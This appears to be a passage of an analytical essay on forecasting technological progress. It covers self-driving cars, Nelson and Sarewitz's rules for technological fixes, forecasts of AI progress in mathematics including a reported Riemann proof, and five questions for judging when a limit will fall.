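Self-driving cars had working prototypes by 2005. In 2004 the defence agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 150 miles of desert, and the best entry travelled a little over seven miles. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2007 six finished a course on mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired some of the leading engineers and started its own project, now called Waymo, in 2009.

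Many companies then promised a service within a few years.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012, cars for ordinary people within five years | Driverless rides for the public in part of Phoenix from October 2020 |
| Ford | In 2016, cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer it backed, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft | In 2016, most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
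| General Motors | In 2017, a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Tesla | In 2019, over a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, with employees on board |

*Promises about self-driving cars and their results.*

McKinsey estimated that the self-driving industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022, nearly a third of Apollo's cost. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise, and Apple reportedly spent a similar amount on a car project that it cancelled in 2024 without offering rides. Uber gave its self-driving unit to another company in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

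#### Why it took so long

Driving in ordinary traffic proved much easier than handling rare events. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on the business 14 months later.

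It is also very slow to show that a car is safe. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09n / 100,000,000)

If self-driving cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, the chance of driving 275 million miles without a death would be about 5%. A company would therefore need to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as people. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, who made this calculation in 2016, pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. The company might have to start again after a major change to its software.

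Companies can simulate many more situations, but only those that somebody has thought to include or a car has already encountered. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but the Austin school district reported more cases afterwards. That December, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and left many of Waymo's cars blocking the streets.

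#### How far the cars have come

Waymo nonetheless runs a large commercial service. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver and, by the company's comparison, had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people driving in the same places. That was too few miles to draw strong conclusions about deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would cause only about 1.4 over that distance.

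The Chinese company Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee in the car in January 2026.

Waymo's driverless service meets the practical standard for a solved problem in certain places, such as San Francisco, where a passenger can hand over the whole job of driving. But Waymo expands one city at a time and maps the streets in advance, and its cars can get advice from remote staff in situations the software can't resolve. LeCun's complaint that nobody has built a car that can drive itself in any location was still fair when the service passed 400,000 rides a week.

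The size of the budget doesn't explain who succeeded. Google spent only about $1.1 billion on its self-driving project from 2009 to 2015, while General Motors later spent almost ten times as much and quit. Waymo has since raised about $27 billion, so it clearly needed a lot of money, but it also had an owner that kept funding it for over 15 years. It also benefited from outside research, because neural networks became much better at recognising objects after AlexNet in 2012, three years after Google began. The case supports the argument that one success among many well-funded attempts is enough, but anyone who invested because of the original timetables would have good reason to feel misled.

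### Nelson's explanation

The economist Richard Nelson asked in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* why a country that could put people on the Moon could not give many of its poorer citizens safety, health care and good schools. His answer was partly that nobody knew how. According to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Apollo's engineers could improve proven technology, agreed on their goal and could easily see what worked. The programme also needed little from the public except money. People who want to reduce poverty disagree about its causes and even about what would count as success.

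Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, develops this into a more general theory. He accepts that some fields advance faster because they get more money. Drug companies, for instance, do little research on certain tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But many needs remain unmet even where a solution would be very profitable, so he looks for another cause.

He thinks the most important one is how well people can experiment. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel without building the whole plane, and the result was a good guide to how the wing would behave in flight. Research away from the workplace can help like this only if a method works the same way outside the laboratory and other people can repeat it. Researchers can then build on one another's results, and the experiments also help them understand why a method works.

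Teaching has few of these advantages. A method that works in one school often fails in another, because results depend heavily on the teacher's skill, the other children and life at home. It may also take years to find out whether the pupils benefited. Nelson concludes that spending heavily on improving practice is a poor bet where understanding is weak, though he notes that scientists often make this argument out of self-interest.

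He thinks reliable trial and error can produce progress without much theory and can help create the theory later, so his argument differs from the usual case for basic research. Sailors used lime juice to prevent scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. This worked because lime juice is easy to identify and hard to take incorrectly, and its effect was clear.

### The three rules

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, turned these ideas into three rules for judging when research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their article in *Nature*:

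1. The technology must largely contain the link between cause and effect. A vaccine prevents a disease even when the health system around it works badly.
2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial measures.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines with the teaching of reading, where no method has won lasting acceptance and there is little good evidence of improvement over a century. They say that when a programme doesn't meet their rules, its backers should describe it as a long-term search for knowledge with a significant chance of failure.

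| Programme | Cause and effect | Clear results | Working core at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes, in smaller rockets |
| War on cancer | For some cancers | Yes for deaths, but slowly | For some cancers |
| Fifth Generation | For deduction, not for language | For speed, less so for conversation | For deduction, not for language |
| Self-driving cars | Mostly | Yes for crashes, but deaths need huge mileages | Yes, in limited conditions |

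*How the four programmes compare with the three rules.*

The rules fit Apollo well, as expected, since Nelson had been thinking about Apollo for over 30 years. They are also useful for cancer if applied to each type separately. Doctors found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, while breast and prostate cancer remained hard to cure. But these categories can change. Nelson used breast cancer as an example of frustration in 2002, and by 2022 the American death rate from it was 44% below its 1989 level.

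The Fifth Generation project shows how hindsight can affect the answers. In 1982 an official could reasonably have said that it met all three rules. Logic programs worked, engineers could count deductions per second, and many AI researchers believed that reasoning consisted largely of deduction. We can see that the project fails the first rule only because we now know that deduction was not enough for language. A planner using the rules needs to know what causes success, which is often what the research is supposed to find out.

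The rules correctly predicted the eventual outcome for self-driving cars, but not how long it would take. A car that drives itself does nearly the whole job, crashes are easy to count, and working prototypes existed in 2007. Yet it took another 13 years to open one driverless service to the public in part of one city, and most of the companies that tried gave up. The third rule doesn't specify how good the core has to be, and a prototype that can drive for a few hours on a test course may be much further from a product than it looks.

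The third rule can also be too strict. When the United States began its atomic bomb programme in 1942, nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction, but the country had a bomb three years later. Physicists understood the process well enough to plan a device that didn't exist yet. Strong theory can apparently sometimes take the place of a working core.

Foray and colleagues argue that Apollo is the wrong model for most of today's social problems, partly because NASA both paid for the technology and was its only user, so nobody else had to adopt it. The rules cover this condition only indirectly. Waymo has to persuade regulators and passengers, and compete with taxis that already work.

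Given these weaknesses, it makes sense to use the rules as a first filter rather than a forecast. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz similarly propose using them to screen technologies before policymakers make a fuller choice.

### How AI differs from the earlier programmes

AI researchers can experiment much faster than most people in these programmes could. A cancer researcher must wait five years to measure five-year survival, while a developer can give a model thousands of mathematics problems and have the scores within a day. By Nelson's theory, this should allow rapid progress even though nobody fully understands how the models work, much as sailors could prevent scurvy without knowing about vitamins. The advantage is smaller when a test is a poor guide to real work, and for ideas whose benefits appear only in very large models, since each trial is then expensive and slow.

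Models are also easy to copy. A company can run exact copies of a model on as many chips as it can afford, whereas a good teacher can't pass on all of her skill to another school. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same model without wondering whether they have reproduced it properly. Waymo can copy its driving software as easily, but it still needs cars, maps and permission to operate in each new city. Easy copying therefore helps most with work that people do entirely on computers.

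AI can also help to improve itself, as METR found when it studied Anthropic's research, whereas a Saturn rocket couldn't design its successor. Earlier programmes improved their own tools, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people had to do most of the thinking.

These advantages might even spread to some of the fields that Nelson considered difficult. He suggested that people could sometimes make progress by turning a social skill into a machine, because they could then test changes to it. In 2002 he thought it highly uncertain how far this could go in education. A school could now give thousands of pupils the same AI tutor and change one thing at a time, which it could never do with human teachers. The school would still have to wait years to see how well the pupils did as adults, and parents and teachers might not agree on what the tutor should be trying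 to achieve.

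## Can one forecast which limit will fall next?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, in some cases by decades. But several well-known predictions that AI would soon replace people at work were premature. This mixed record can't show which limit will fall next, but it does suggest what to ask about a limit before predicting that it will fall.

### Forecasts about mathematics

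In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH test of competition problems, commissioned forecasts about it through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best AI score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). He had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Its members gave AI only about a one in four chance of beating 50.3% by 2026.

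The size of the first error was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the very day the forecasts came due. If it had waited a day, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. Luck can't explain the longer-range error, though. The Hypermind forecasters expected just over 50% by June 2025, and models had reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to the Metaculus question set by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. (Metaculus is a public forecasting site.)

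Some forecasts improved once Minerva existed. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own prediction of the score for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the actual score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range (Steinhardt, 2023). Most of the possible sources of improvement he had listed came about, although he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more text. He hadn't foreseen the new method, but he could judge fairly well how far it would go in a year.

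The Olympiad gold medal also surprised most forecasters. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

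One low estimate doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong, since things with an 8% chance happen about one time in 12. But AI also beat most expectations on the tournament's three other AI tests. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because better language models raised scores on several tests at once, so the superforecasters probably made one large mistake about those models rather than four separate ones.

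Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had made a bet about the same medal. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Since Yudkowsky thought the result at least twice as likely, someone who trusted both men equally before should now favour his view by about two to one. That is a modest change, and the medal depended partly on the year's problems. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The models solved the other five. In a usual year they might have solved four, the number that left Google DeepMind's programs a point short of gold in 2024.

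| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | Just over 50% on MATH by June 2025 | 94.8% by the end of 2024 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% chance of the same | Gold standard in July 2025 |
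| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054 | Riemann proof in November 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year | Riemann proof in November 2026 |
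| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis solved in the 2040s | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis solved in 2035 | November 2026 |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | "Maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 |

*Forecasts about AI and mathematics. The date for the AI researchers is their median estimate.*

### The Millennium problems

The largest errors concerned the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize problems. The 2054 estimate comes from a survey cited in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by December 2027.

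Later evidence didn't improve forecasts much. thezvi reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of other results, but Metaculus users still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. He notes that many of them don't update their estimates, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude did no better. Asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

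Reports of Tao's forecast differ. thezvi quotes him as saying, 35 days before the announcement, that the problem needed "something beyond current AI". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he thought people and AI might solve it by 2050, which would be consistent with a solution in 2026. But The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* says that he didn't expect a solution before 2050, and that it would take a new kind of mathematics. After the proof, he said "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". He may therefore have been right that using current AI on the problem was a poor way to gain new understanding, but wrong about how soon AI could help prove the theorem.

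A few people were much closer. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. The superforecaster Dan Mayland took this seriously and gave a 40% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. The experts and superforecasters on the same panel gave median forecasts of about 20%.

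thezvi also found a post from July 2026 that put the fall of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, the day the Lean community certified the proof. But its writer imagined a proof short enough to fit in a tweet, followed by one that P equals NP. With enough people guessing, somebody will get the date right.

#### What the questions count as a solution

Many of these forecasts still have no official result. Mayland's panel was predicting when the Clay Institute would accept a solution, which takes at least two years from publication, so he put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. The Lean and Mathlib communities have "full confidence" in the Riemann proof, but the proof can't settle the panel's question yet. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which covers the same problems, requires an AI to work without human help and a journal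 to publish its proof. Alpöge guided Claude, so his proof might never count, however many people accept it. With definitions this strict, a forecaster can be wrong about the technology and still score well.

#### Overreacting to a surprise

After the Riemann proof, a betting market's estimate of the probability that someone would settle the P versus NP question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, which would make sense if a Riemann proof were 19 times as likely when P versus NP was going to be settled by then as when it wasn't. thezvi, who generally expects rapid progress, thought 5% had been too low but that the market had now overreacted.

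### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, speak to patients and carry out procedures.

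In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Hinton's prediction, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Altman's forecast is harder to grade than the others because he wrote "might". Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September, only the Olympiad medal had come true. The promises about self-driving cars followed the same pattern.

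These examples suggest that people underestimate AI on tasks a program can check and overestimate how soon it will take over jobs. One plausible reason is that companies need equipment, permission and customers before a new ability changes much, which is why Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

He applied this idea to driverless taxis, which provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Assuming their share would double every year, he forecast about 2.2% for 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. The 2027 figure will be a good test of his reasoning, because he was more optimistic than the same panel about Millennium problems.

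But the rule has exceptions in both directions.

| Forecast | Made | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs recognise 70.4% of pictures altered to fool them by June 2022 | 2021 | They did somewhat worse | Too optimistic |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 2025 | 5.7% | Too pessimistic |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | 2025 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Too pessimistic |
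| No large effect on output or employment by late 2026 | 2025 | None so far | Roughly right |

*Forecasts that don't fit the simple rule, from Steinhardt and Todd.*

The Hypermind forecasters were too optimistic about how well programs would recognise pictures that someone had altered, even though another program can easily check the answers. As with prompt injection, an opponent was trying to make the programs fail. Perhaps people overestimate progress in such cases, but one result from 2022 is very little evidence for that.

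The forecasts about revenue and everyday use, which concern deployment, were too low. One explanation is that people can use a tool while it is still imperfect, but an employer who wants to replace a worker needs the tool to handle nearly the whole job. For example, a radiologist who checks a program's suggestions can catch its mistakes. If this explanation is right, forecasters should treat the use of AI and the replacement of workers as separate questions.

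#### Who makes the forecasts

The forecasts differ in who made them as well as in subject. Most of those that were too early came from executives or famous researchers, and most of those that were too late came from panels. Todd thinks only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and not by much. He suggests that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The tournament partly avoids this problem because the same people answered every question. They underestimated AI's progress on tests, but they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. The hydrogen and carbon dioxide results fit the idea that physical equipment arrives later than forecast, though they aren't evidence about AI.

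These forecasts are not a random sample. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately records "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are likely to be extreme. Tournament organisers prefer questions with clear answers, which favours test scores. A list of settled predictions will also contain too many breakthroughs that came sooner than expected, because some mistaken forecasts take longer to settle. Everyone already knows that an estimate of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was too late, but nobody could mark a 2026 prediction that AI would run a hospital by 2035 as wrong before 2035.

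### Five questions to ask about a limit

The record still gives some guidance. A forecaster should first describe the limit precisely, with a date and a test for whether it has fallen, and then ask five questions.

**Is there an automatic check?** A check is most useful when it measures the right thing and no opponent can adapt to it. In science, a check can mislead people for a long time. In *Terence Tao*, his interview with the mathematician, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centered model. An AI trained only to improve its predictions might have rejected the better idea.

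**Is there a measured trend?** Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Even the median of all their forecasts did not beat it, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

A model scoring near zero on a test has little room to show improvement, so it is better to extend the trend in its odds of success, p/(1 − p), than the trend in its score, p. If a model scores 2% and its odds triple every year, its score rises to about 6% after one year, 16% after two, 36% after three and 83% after five. A straight line through the first two scores would give only 21% after five years. Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as smaller than one from 10% to 20%.

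**Does any method already work some of the time?** If a method works 1% of the time, firms can pay for more attempts and train on the successes. If nothing works at all, they need a new idea, and it is much harder to predict when one will come. The 2021 estimate that MATH would need about 10³⁵ parameters went wrong because it extended the trend of a method that others soon replaced.

**Are experiments quick and cheap?** A team that gets results within a day can correct hundreds of mistakes while another team finishes one trial. Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models.

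**Does the extrapolated cost fit a feasible budget?** If success would cost C today, a firm can spend B, and the cost halves every h years, the wait is roughly

t = h × log₂(C/B)

For example, if a problem would cost $1 trillion to solve today and the cost halves every eight months, a firm that can spend $10 billion would have to wait about four and a half years. That halving time is a published estimate for pretraining, so it may be wrong for other kinds of work. The formula can't be used until someone can estimate C, which usually requires at least a few successes.

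Nobody has tested these questions on a large set of past limits, so there is no reliable formula for turning the answers into a probability. Whether a partly working method exists probably deserves the most weight. The questions overlap with Nelson and Sarewitz's three rules but add cost and speed, which matter for predicting when a limit will fall.

### Two worked examples

The table applies the questions to research mathematics, using what people knew at the end of 2024, and to lasting learning from experience, using what they know in December 2026. Both forecasts cover about three years from those dates.

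| Question | Research mathematics, end of 2024 | Lasting learning, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What would count as success? | By the end of 2027, AI finds most of a proof that settles an open problem specialists had called important | By the end of 2029, a model learns an unfamiliar office job over three months about as well as a new employee, without getting noticeably worse at other work |
| Automatic check? | Yes, in Lean | For remembering facts, but not for doing most jobs well |
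| Measured trend? | Steep for contests, very little data for research | No widely accepted measure |
| Partly working method? | Yes, for Olympiad problems | Yes, in small models |
| Quick, cheap experiments? | Yes | For small models, but a full trial takes months |
| Feasible cost? | Unknown, with no success rate on important open problems | Unknown, with no success in a frontier model |
| Probability | 35–60% | 20–40% |

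*The probabilities are judgments based on the answers, not the output of a formula.*

#### Research mathematics

AlphaProof's results at the 2024 Olympiad showed that developers already had a method they could improve and a reliable way to score it. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that this system was specialised. When the 2025 American Olympiad was held, the best general-purpose models could solve two of its six problems. The main doubt was whether success in contests would carry over to problems that take experts years. Together, the progress and this doubt justified a range of probabilities well below certainty but well above what a median estimate of 2054 implies.

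An OpenAI model met the standard in May 2026, when it disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. This isn't a fair test of the five questions, since anyone choosing a range now knows the answer. Beforehand, the evidence looked unclear even to specialists. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, recorded after the 2025 Olympiad, Litt still put AI at about the level of a contest problem and thought it might settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year.

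The same answers would have supported a much lower probability for a particular famous problem. In 2024 nobody could tell how far the method was from proving the Riemann hypothesis, so a forecast of 5–10% by the end of 2027 would have been defensible. Todd calls his own 7% forecast for any Millennium problem "woefully off", but one surprise can't show that the forecast was unreasonable when he made it.

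A forecaster in 2024 should have raised the range above 75% after seeing a model settle even a minor research question that several specialists had tried to answer. The forecaster should have lowered it below 20% if contest scores had stopped rising through a tenfold increase in training, even though higher scores were still possible.

#### Lasting learning from experience

Researchers have greatly reduced forgetting in small models, so a method for lasting learning partly works. But there is no trend from which to forecast further progress, and a program can't easily check whether somebody has learned a job well. The small-model results also may not carry over to a frontier model that has to take in months of new work.

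In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two. Todd found that company leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as they say, which would put the solution between early 2027 and early 2032. The end of 2029 is near the middle of that period, so the probability of a solution by then would be about 50% if Amodei had been certain and Todd's rule were dependable. But Amodei wasn't certain, and the rule comes from only 18 months of forecasts. For these reasons, and because there is no trend, the estimate here is 20–40%. A much lower estimate would repeat the mistake of forecasters who assumed that an unsolved problem was far from being solved.

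The most useful evidence would be a published trial with a frontier model that kept learning for several months. If independent testers found that the model improved steadily at unfamiliar work and lost no more than 2% on its older tasks, the chance of success by the end of 2029 should rise above 60%. If no developer has managed even a one-month version by the end of 2028, that chance should fall below 10%.
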